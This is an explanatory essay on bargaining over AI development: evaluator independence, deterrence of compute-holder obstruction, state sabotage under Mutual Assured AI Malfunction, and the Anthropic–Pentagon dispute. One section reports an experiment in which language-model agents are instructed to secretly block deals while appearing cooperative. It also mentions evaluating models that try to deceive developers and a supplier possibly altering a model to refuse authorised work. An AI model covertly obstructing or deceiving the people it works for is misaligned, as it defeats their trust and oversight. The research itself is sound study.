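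Outside checks also depend on employees' willingness to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

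#### Evaluators need the laboratory too

An evaluator depends on the laboratory for access, much as the builders depend on the holder. It may also want another contract, which the laboratory can give to someone else. Even an evaluator funded by donations needs the laboratory to give it access to an unreleased model.

Financial ties to a laboratory can make an evaluator's dependence on it worse. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The choice of Accenture is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluating frontier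 models, which include financial independence from the company. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, the fourth of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion.

None of this shows that any of these evaluators has softened a finding, but there is good evidence from another industry that the arrangement affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report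 falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

AI companies could copy most of this by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign evaluators from a qualified list. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. It is also harder to check an evaluation by repeating it when two competent teams can disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its developers. A log of chip-hours is closer to a pollution reading, because a second auditor who counts the same records should get nearly the same number.

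## Deterring obstruction without provoking it

The builders can use a log and an auditor to find out that the holder has withheld compute, but not why. The reason matters because a threat that stops one holder from obstructing a project may push another into it. *Obstruction* here means withholding, delaying or degrading the resource, or blocking agreement, to stop or reshape the project.

### Three reasons to obstruct

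Some holders obstruct to get a larger share. In the running example, the holder gets 55 from the project and could earn 30 elsewhere. If it delays the compute until the builders raise its payoff to 65, it gains 10. Such a holder wants the project to succeed, and will stop once it loses more than 10 from the delay.

Others sincerely doubt that the project is safe. Suppose the holder sees a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 1,000. Cooperation is then worth only 55 − 50 = 5 to it, so it prefers its other customers. The builders would need a penalty of more than 25 to win its cooperation. Test results that lowered its estimate to 2 per cent would change its decision without a penalty, because cooperation would then be worth 55 − 20 = 35. And if the holder is right about the danger, builders who rely on a penalty will have suppressed a correct warning.

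A holder may also fear that the builders might stop paying once the project succeeds. They need its chips until then, but afterwards they may earn enough to buy their own. A holder that expects them to stop paying may refuse to help even if it thinks the project is safe and the price is fair.

### When the builders can't promise to keep the deal

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one can't credibly promise to keep it. James Fearon made it one of his main explanations for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is usually a peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a side that is growing stronger will be able to demand a new division later, and nobody can stop it, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

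In the example, let *q* be the chance that the builders break the deal after success and leave the holder with nothing. The holder expects 55(1 − *q*) from cooperating and 30 from its other customers, so it obstructs when

$$55(1-q)<30,\quad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac{25}{55}\approx 45\%.$$

If the builders can impose a penalty of 10 for obstruction, the value of the holder's alternative falls to 20, and the holder obstructs only when *q* exceeds 35/55, or about 64 per cent. The penalty therefore deters a holder that puts *q* at 50 per cent, but not one that puts it at 70 per cent.

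The threat may also change the holder's estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 50 per cent, so that cooperation is worth 27.5 to the holder and the penalty should be enough to make it cooperate. If the holder concludes from the threat that the builders will use any power they get, and raises its estimate to 70 per cent, cooperation is worth only 16.5 and it refuses despite the penalty. If the builders had reassured the holder enough to lower its estimate to 40 per cent, cooperation would have been worth 33 and they wouldn't have needed a penalty.

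Kind words alone won't reassure the holder, because builders who planned to cheat would say the same things. The builders can pay part of the money before they succeed. If the holder puts *q* at 60 per cent, it needs about 13.3 of its 55 early, because 13.3 + 0.4 × 41.7 = 30. The builders should pay this as the compute arrives, so that the holder still has a reason to deliver. They can also deposit a pledge with a bank, or give the holder some power that lasts after the project succeeds, such as one of the keys needed to run the finished system.

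Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why the speed of the change matters. Suppose the project earns 10 while the builders still need the holder and 90 afterwards, when the holder can keep only 15 of it. Even if the builders hand over everything they earn early, the holder gets 25, less than its outside option of 30. If the change is slower, so that the project earns 30 early and 70 later, and the holder can keep 10 of the 70, the builders can offer it up to 40. A sudden breakthrough is therefore harder to bargain over than steady progress, even if the total is the same.

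### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more from it than they would gain. If the holder would gain *G* by obstructing, and the builders would detect this with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*, deterrence requires *pF* > *G*. For example, if the holder would gain 10 and expects to be caught half the time, the penalty must be above 20.

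The builders must also want to carry out the threat when the time comes. Suppose they expect to keep 45, the holder demands another 10, and they threaten to walk out. They would keep 35 by giving in but only 20 by walking out, so the holder has little reason to believe them. The threat becomes credible if they could switch to a second supplier and keep 40. It can also be credible if they deal with several holders and giving in to one would encourage the others to make similar demands.

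Another remedy is to make the penalty automatic. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, imagines a consortium of AI developers who share their trained models. A member would lose access within 72 hours of a verified violation, without a political argument over whether to punish it. Minor deviations would bring only a warning. Automatic penalties make a mistaken finding more harmful, because nobody has time to correct it before the member loses access.

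Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance. A guard who threatens to shoot anyone taking another step has to convince people that he won't shoot if they stand still. To put this in the example's terms, let *a* be the chance that the builders punish the holder even though it cooperates. The condition for deterrence becomes

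$$(p-a)F>G.$$

With *p* = 50 per cent, *a* = 20 per cent and a gain of 10, the penalty has to exceed 33.3, compared with 20 if *a* were zero. If *a* equals *p*, no penalty is large enough. Builders create this situation if they respond to a quarrel by announcing that they will replace the holder as soon as they can. The holder will then lose their business whether or not it obstructs, so the threat of losing it no longer deters obstruction.

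Schelling also distinguished between deterring someone from acting and *compelling* them to act. A holder that hasn't cut off the compute can comply with a threat by doing nothing, and nobody will know whether the threat had any effect, but once it has cut off the compute, it must restore it by a deadline, in public and under pressure. The builders should therefore state the consequences of obstruction in the contract, before either side has a position to defend.

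### Expecting to deal with each other again

The builders may not need an explicit threat if the holder wants their future business. Suppose the two sides make the same deal every year, and the holder gains 25 a year over its outside option. It could make an extra 60 in any one year by breaking the deal, perhaps by selling the promised compute to a desperate competitor, but the builders would then never deal with it again.

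Let *δ* be the holder's *discount factor*, which is what 1 next year is worth to it today. Breaking the promise costs it 25 in every later year, worth 25*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. It keeps the promise if

$$\frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 60,\quad\text{that is, if } \delta\ge\frac{60}{85}\approx 0.71.$$

Young applies the same standard condition to cooperation among AI developers, although with only a sketch of a proof for that setting.

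The discount factor reflects both the holder's impatience and the chance that the relationship will end anyway. A holder that values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's, but sees only a 70 per cent chance that the builders will still be in business, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.67, so it will break the promise. Builders who are visibly running out of money may therefore find their supplier less reliable when they need it most.

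The holder's discount factor also has to be higher if the builders are less likely to notice a breach. Young assumes that an audit has an 80 per cent chance of catching a developer who is breaking the rules. If the builders had the same chance of noticing the breach, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75. With a 50 per cent chance, it would have to be at least 0.83.

The builders needn't refuse to deal with the holder forever, though. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 25 in each of the next three years is equivalent to losing about 61 today, just enough to outweigh the 60. A fixed period of exclusion seems better than a permanent one, since the holder may have had an accident and the builders may still need its compute.

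This kind of cooperation can fail from the start if both sides know when it will end. In the last year, the holder has no future business to lose, so it takes the 60. The builders expect this and won't deal with the holder that year. That leaves the holder with nothing to lose in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

People don't usually follow this reasoning all the way. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had students play 25 games of ten rounds each. In any single round, a player always earned more by cheating. Experienced players typically cooperated until near the end of a game and then stopped, and as the series went on, they tended to plan to stop earlier. In the SovSim games, GPT-4o's king similarly took little until the last round.

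To deter obstruction in the last year, the builders can have a bank withhold at least 60 in total from the earlier payments until after the final delivery. An uncertain end date also helps. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, the holder's discount factor can still be as high as 0.9. But if the project would make the holder unnecessary, both sides can see the end approaching, and the holder may grow more afraid of losing its power as the work succeeds.

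### What people do with threats

In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had two players each run an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt. A trip earned 60 cents minus one cent for every second it took. The shortest route included a one-lane stretch that the trucks had to cross in opposite directions. Each player also had a longer private route, but using it lost money. The obvious solution was to take turns on the shortest route.

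In one version, Acme controlled a gate that could block Bolt's truck on the short route. In another, each player had a gate. The average earnings over 20 trips, rounded to the nearest cent, were:

| | No gates | Only Acme has a gate | Both have gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | $1.22 | −$1.19 | −$4.07 |
| Bolt | $0.81 | −$2.87 | −$4.69 |
| Together | $2.03 | −$4.06 | −$8.75 |

Acme did worse when it had the only gate than when neither side had one. Bolt did badly when only Acme had a gate, and even worse when both did. Deutsch and Krauss concluded that people who can threaten each other will tend to do so, and that the other side will resist to avoid losing face.

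Later researchers questioned how far this result extends. The original game used imaginary money, and when Philip Gallo repeated it in 1966 with real money at stake, players cooperated much more. The gate also combined a threat with harm, since closing it blocked the other truck. Robert Shomer, Alice Davis and Harold Kelley separated the two in another 1966 study and found that the ability to threaten did not necessarily make bargaining worse. Some players could use the threat as a signal to coordinate. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of giving each side an easy way to block the other than about threats in general.

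Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach studied the threat of a fine in *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003). They adapted the game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the amount is tripled, and the trustee can return some of it. Each player started with 10 units. The investor also named the amount they wanted back and, in one version, could choose in advance to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less.

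Trustees returned about 41 per cent of the tripled money when no fine was possible, about 30 per cent when the investor threatened a fine, and about 48 per cent when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. The threat reduced returns most when the investor asked for an unfairly large share, and much less when the request was fair.

The fine was also small, so a trustee who had received 30 units and kept everything could pay 4 and still have most of the money. Penalties have supported cooperation in other experiments. For example, Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) found that contributions to a common fund stayed much higher when members could pay to punish each other than when they couldn't. The builders may do best to have a penalty available, ask for something fair, and not begin the relationship by threatening to use the penalty.

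### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival state can obstruct an AI project by attacking its data centres, even if it supplies the project with nothing. It may want to if it expects to be powerless once the project succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

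*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could use the danger of sabotage as a deterrent, which it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) after the *mutual assured destruction* (MAD) of nuclear strategy. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this should decide not to try.

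*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why fear of a common disaster might not be enough to restrain an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, suppose a first strike costs *I*, disarms the enemy with probability *π*, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs *D*. An attacker strikes only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^*=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the prize has to exceed 122 if the strike works 90 per cent of the time, and 1,020 if it works half the time. Greater destruction therefore makes an attack less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* has no effect on the decision, because a state that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely when its rival will go ahead anyway. MAIM is supposed to change this by making whoever goes ahead likely to fail.

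#### How the sabotage would escalate

The attacks would follow an *escalation ladder*, a sequence from mild to severe. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. The mild attacks give the target a chance to stop before the severe ones begin. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that physical attacks could target energy infrastructure as well as data centres.

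In a later paper on the proposal, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that states discuss in advance which developments would lead to sabotage. Their main example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and keep designing better successors. They also want states to inspect each other's projects and to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

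Remaining vulnerable on purpose has a precedent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which says mutual threats of sabotage may emerge by default, cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited missile defences because they might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

#### Would it deter anyone?

MIRI considers the lack of a clear red line the most serious flaw in MAIM. Rivals can deter a state from an act only if they can tell when it is about to commit it. Fully automated AI research would come so late that rivals might have little time to respond. Progress towards it is also gradual, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly compares MAIM with MAD, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

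Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the reasoning circular because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

Sabotage might also only delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a corrupted model. MIRI mentions the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

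Because a successful project would be worth so much, sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state from attempting one. Suppose a project costs a state 100 and would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded. The project is worth trying at any chance of success above 10 per cent, so sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If sabotage is less reliable than that, rivals have to threaten something else, such as the target's other industries or its armed forces. MIRI warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

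Even perfectly reliable sabotage might give a state little reason to stop its own AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

Fearon doubts that states have such a strong reason to attack. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To avoid retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy or disable all of its enemy's weapons on the first attempt, without being able to test the attack realistically beforehand. Even if it built a perfect missile shield,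 its enemy might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its cities. Fearon therefore sees no military advantage in reaching AGI first that would justify a preventive attack.

Leaders might attack if they believed otherwise. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that perception can differ from reality. Rendall and colleagues expect some restraint because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not succeed, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

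#### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many critics judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, which relies on retaliation after an attack, so a country has to survive the first strike and know who launched it. Under MAIM, states sabotage a dangerous project before it is finished. They don't need to survive an attack, and the target doesn't need to know who carried out the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has taken down the American power grid. That may be evidence that the ambiguity works, though potential attackers could have had other reasons not to try. They also say that most projections put months to years between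 an intelligence recursion and superintelligence.

They argue that the danger of war comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. Without an agreed set of escalating responses, frightened states would attack on poor information. Even a state determined to keep racing would have to spend resources protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions to rivals.

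These replies deal well with the comparison to MAD but are less convincing on whether the threat would make a state stop. Slowing a determined rival and learning its intentions are useful, but they don't amount to deterring it. Schelling's requirement also still applies, because a government that stops its own project has to believe that its rivals will stop theirs and won't attack its data centres anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that pressure from deterrence will lead states to accept verification, but until it does, each government has little reason to believe either.

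#### Giving more states an off-switch

MAIM is mainly about the United States and China. In a multi-sovereign variant, an international organisation would gather most of the advanced computing power at a few known sites, and every member state would have some way to stop dangerous work there. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could use remote off-switches without waiting for the rest. States with the weapons to do so could destroy a site as a last resort, so the organisation would build the sites far from cities.

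This would give smaller countries some protection and prevent a few powerful members from shielding a dangerous project. But it would also let a minority demand something in return for leaving the project running, as the builders' supplier could in the earlier examples. More fundamentally, states would have to hand over most of their advanced computing power before the arrangement could work. If they trusted each other enough to do that, they would probably have less need for deterrence.

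#### Threatening less

MIRI would move the red line earlier, to things rivals can see, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would make deterrence easier but would also delay some of AI's benefits. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wants penalties tied to defined safety and security standards. They would begin with measures such as tariffs and restricted access to chips, and military action would be threatened only in extreme cases. He sees an important difference between enforcing a known standard and attacking a project because no standard exists.

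*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging sabotage by making the wider AI system more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a different suggestion, by Baum and colleagues, that rival AI powers could live in relative peace if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

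These ideas conflict with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience is safer if the greater danger is that a state will attack a harmless project out of fear, but less safe if the greater danger is that a state will build something uncontrollable, because it protects a project that everyone else needs to stop.

### Making cooperation easier without threats

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety when each is tempted to rush. Four are about payoffs and one is about trust. The same conditions can help the builders and the holder cooperate.

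Suppose each side must decide whether to invest fully in the joint project before knowing what the other will do. Here are some made-up payoffs for the holder:

- 55 if both sides cooperate
- 10 if it cooperates and the builders don't
- 45 if it takes advantage of builders who cooperate
- 30 if neither side cooperates

If *t* is the chance that the builders cooperate, the holder does so when 55*t* + 10(1 − *t*) is greater than 45*t* + 30(1 − *t*), which requires *t* to be above two-thirds. Any of these changes would lower the requirement to one-half:

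- *A larger shared gain.* Mutual success brings the holder 65 instead of 55.
- *Less exposure.* The holder keeps 20 instead of 10 if the builders let it down, perhaps because they pay in stages.
- *Less advantage from cheating.* Taking advantage of the builders brings 35 instead of 45.
- *A larger shared loss.* The holder gets 20 instead of 30 if cooperation fails on both sides.

The remaining condition is trust, *t*. To improve the conditions for cooperation, Askell and colleagues suggested that companies correct mistaken beliefs about one another, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to outside oversight, and reward high safety standards. Their argument was theoretical, and they did not test whether companies that followed this advice cooperated more.

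The advice also works less well for a holder that expects to end up with nothing if the project succeeds. Such a holder doesn't believe it will receive the 55, so raising the figure to 65 changes little. Paying in stages still helps, because the holder keeps what it has already received.

A threatened penalty can reduce the holder's gain from taking advantage of the builders, which is one of the four changes to the payoffs. But if the holder takes the threat as a sign of bad intentions, its trust, *t*, also falls. In this example, a penalty of 10 lowers the trust the holder needs to cooperate from 67 to 50 per cent. If the threat also lowers its actual trust from 60 to 45 per cent, the holder still doesn't have enough trust to cooperate.

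## Telling obstruction from honest disagreement, and responding

When a holder refuses a request, the builders often can't tell whether it is *honest*, meaning the objection it gives is its real one, or *hostile*, meaning it secretly wants to stop the project. Either kind can refuse politely and give a plausible reason, so the builders have to judge from how the holder behaves over several requests.

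### What refusals are worth as evidence

Suppose the builders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the holder is hostile. They believe hostile holders refuse 80 per cent of requests and honest ones refuse 30 per cent. Out of 100 such holders, 20 are hostile and 16 of those refuse the first request. The other 80 are honest and 24 of those refuse. So 16 of the 40 refusals come from hostile holders, and one refusal raises the builders' estimate from 20 to 40 per cent. A second raises it to 64 per cent and a third to 83 per cent.

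The general rule is easiest to write as odds. After *n* refusals, the odds that the holder is hostile are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{n}.$$

Agreements are also evidence. A hostile holder agrees 20 per cent of the time and an honest one 70 per cent, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the holder is hostile by 2/7. If a holder refuses three times and then agrees once, the probability that it is hostile falls to 58 per cent.

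The result depends heavily on how often the builders think an honest holder would refuse. If they ask for so much that an honest holder would refuse half the time, three refusals raise the estimate to only 51 per cent. Builders who make unreasonable requests therefore learn less from the answers.

The calculation also treats refusals as independent, though they often aren't. An honest holder that refuses a request for 20,000 chips in March because of a power shortage will probably refuse the same request in April. Suppose an honest holder that has refused once refuses again 70 per cent of the time. The second refusal then raises the estimate from 40 to only 43 per cent, and the third to 47 per cent. The builders learn more if they vary their requests instead of repeating one.

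A hostile holder can also choose which requests to refuse. Suppose a quarter of the requests are vital to the project. A hostile holder that refuses all of those and a tenth of the others refuses 32.5 per cent overall, close to an honest holder's 30 per cent. Builders who count every refusal equally can barely tell the two holders apart.

If they count only the vital requests, three refusals raise the estimate to 90 per cent. But vital requests also tend to be burdensome, so an honest holder may refuse them more often too. If an honest holder would refuse 60 per cent of them, three refusals bring the estimate to just 54 per cent. The strongest evidence of obstruction is the refusal of a request that matters a lot to the project and would be easy for the holder to grant, such as a request for a routine signature that the builders need before they can start.

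### An experiment with a hidden blocker

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify a party secretly obstructing them. In its simulation, TASMAN, five copies of a model negotiate on behalf of organisations such as a delivery company, a city transport department and a couriers' guild. A deal settles five issues with four options each, and needs four of the five votes. If no proposal passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without a deal.

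One party, an aviation safety board in the main version, is a covert blocker. Its instructions say that no deal can satisfy it and that it should hide this. They also explain how to refuse selectively, since its vote matters only when it is decisive and voting with the majority at other times will make it look cooperative.

The same five parties play 20 games in a row. The agents don't keep the transcripts, but each carries forward a private trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. All scores start at 0.5. In one of the three scoring methods, the agents use five measures of a party's conduct:

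- *Blame for narrow failures.* When another party's proposal fails by exactly two rejections, the minimum needed, how often is this party one of the two?
- *Support for its own proposals.* What share of the others accept what it proposes?
- *Lone rejections.* How often does it reject a proposal when the other voters would have let it pass?
- *Narrowly failing proposals.* How often do its own proposals fail by exactly two rejections?
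- *Inconsistency.* How often do its votes contradict its stated reasons and priorities?

The agent chooses weights for the five measures and adds them into an obstruction score, reversing the second because support is a good sign. Its new trust score for a party is 70 per cent of the old score plus 30 per cent of one minus the obstruction score. For example, an obstruction score of 0.6 lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.47 after one game.

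In the second method, the agent counts good and bad behaviour and uses a standard statistical formula to turn the counts into a trust score, much like the refusal calculation above. In the third, the agent chooses its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. By the fifth game in the main version, the honest agents trusted the blocker least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments, depending on the model and method. But this knowledge alone didn't significantly raise the number of deals. The percentages of games that ended in a deal, using the third method, were:

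| | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 |

The *hard bargainers* are honest parties instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. The advice was to accept a tolerable deal from trusted parties and to write off the vote of a party that would never agree. The largest gain was 23 percentage points, for Grok. The advice didn't help when the experimenters fixed every score at 0.5, and it had no significant effect when they assigned scores at random, so the agents needed both the advice and accurate scores.

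In many games that ended without a deal, an honest party had proposed one that would have satisfied every honest party, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the blocker. This happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main version, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the blocker, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the blocker's rejection had made its own vote decisive.

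The agents also sometimes confused stubbornness with sabotage. With the five measures, Gemini ranked an honest party below the blocker in about a tenth of comparisons. When it voted on a proposal from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. When Grok chose its own criteria, its hard bargainers trusted the blocker more than the other honest agents did, often because they took steady rejection as a sign of reliability.

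The main lesson applies directly to builders who deal with a committee or several suppliers. Once they suspect one member of obstruction, they should look for a deal everyone else will accept, and avoid holding out for small improvements. The lesson doesn't help much with a single holder, because nobody can outvote the holder.

The experiment has other limits. Every group contained exactly one blocker, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would have accused someone in a group without one. A deal that suited all the honest parties always existed, which real negotiators can't assume. The agents had 20 games to learn from. Sarker and colleagues chose the two models partly because other models already reached deals in over 94 per cent of games or often accepted deals worse than no deal. Gemini benefited much less than Grok from the same advice.

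### Responding, from the cheapest step to the most expensive

The builders rarely need to be certain of the holder's motives before responding. They can start with steps that are worth taking whether the holder is honest or hostile and that also show which it is.

The builders' first step is to ask for reasons, because asking takes almost no effort. An honest holder can usually name the problem and say what would solve it, while a hostile one has to invent a reason that the builders may later disprove. Suppose honest holders give a checkable reason 80 per cent of the time, and hostile ones 30 per cent. If the builders put the probability that the holder is hostile at 64 per cent after two refusals, a checkable reason would lower it to 40 per cent, and failure to give one would raise it to 86 per cent. The builders may also learn that the holder is right about a danger. However, some holders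 can't explain themselves, perhaps because of secrecy laws, and a hostile holder can delay the project for months by giving one reason after another.

If the holder gives a reason for refusing, the builders can offer to change the design to address it. An honest holder should then agree, or at least move closer to agreeing. If it immediately raises a new objection, and then another, that is good evidence that its stated objections were never the real ones. Before starting on the change, the builders should ask the holder to confirm in writing that it will consent if they make it. Offering a redesign has bigger downsides because the new design may be worse and a holder that wins concessions by refusing may refuse more often. The safety floor also limits what the builders can offer.

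A third party can help when the two sides dispute a fact. For example, an independent engineer could look at confidential power records and report only whether the shortage is real. A mediator can also find out privately what each side would accept. But both sides have to agree on the third party, or a court has to have jurisdiction. A court may take a year to answer a narrower question than the one the builders care about.

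The builders can switch to another supplier without proving anything about the holder's motives. Being able to switch also limits what the holder can demand if they decide to stay. But switching may be expensive, and if the holder was honest, the builders lose a good partner needlessly. It can also take months, so they should prepare for it while they are still asking questions.

Stopping is the last resort because it gives a hostile holder what it wanted. Stopping makes sense if no other supplier exists and the holder will almost certainly keep obstructing, if the only design the holder will accept falls below the safety floor, or if its objection turns out to be correct.

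How soon the builders should move down this list depends on their fallback. Suppose that if they stay, they would finish with 45 if the holder is honest but only 10 if it is hostile, because they would waste a year. If *p* is the chance that it is hostile, staying is worth 45 − 35*p*. If switching to a second supplier would net them 30, they should switch once *p* exceeds 43 per cent, which happens at the second refusal. If their only alternative is the smaller project worth 20, they should stay until *p* exceeds 71 per cent, which happens at the third refusal.

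### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, each side controlled something the other wanted. Anthropic had the Claude models, and the government had contracts and legal power over its contractors. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the talks failed.

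In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label allows the government to remove a supplier's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them in government work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports two formal designations, made in March under separate laws.

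The Pentagon didn't want to depend on a supplier that could limit what its software would do. It feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that the model wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic trains the model, builds restrictions into it and could in theory send out updates, but the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment.

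Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way because he was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The company argued in court that the government was punishing it for voicing these concerns publicly.

#### Two courts, two questions

The two designations went to different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Lin wrote that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

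On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the majority said the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions, because this designation didn't require a bad motive.

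Lin examined why the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. The majority's approach makes some sense for a military user, since an honest refusal mid-operation can do as much harm as a hostile one. But a supplier that openly lists what it won't do gives its customer time to find another supplier for those tasks, whereas a saboteur gives no warning. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority was more worried about what Anthropic might do to the model later.

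The government also quickly chose a severe response, the designation. It could have bought its models from another developer and left contractors free to choose theirs. A defender of the designation could reply that software that contractors built on Claude would bring the same restrictions back into military work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option. Anthropic disputed this, but the court accepted his finding.

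Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint. The designation made refusing more costly because it also affects businesses that use Claude and work for the Pentagon. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose material revenue as a result.

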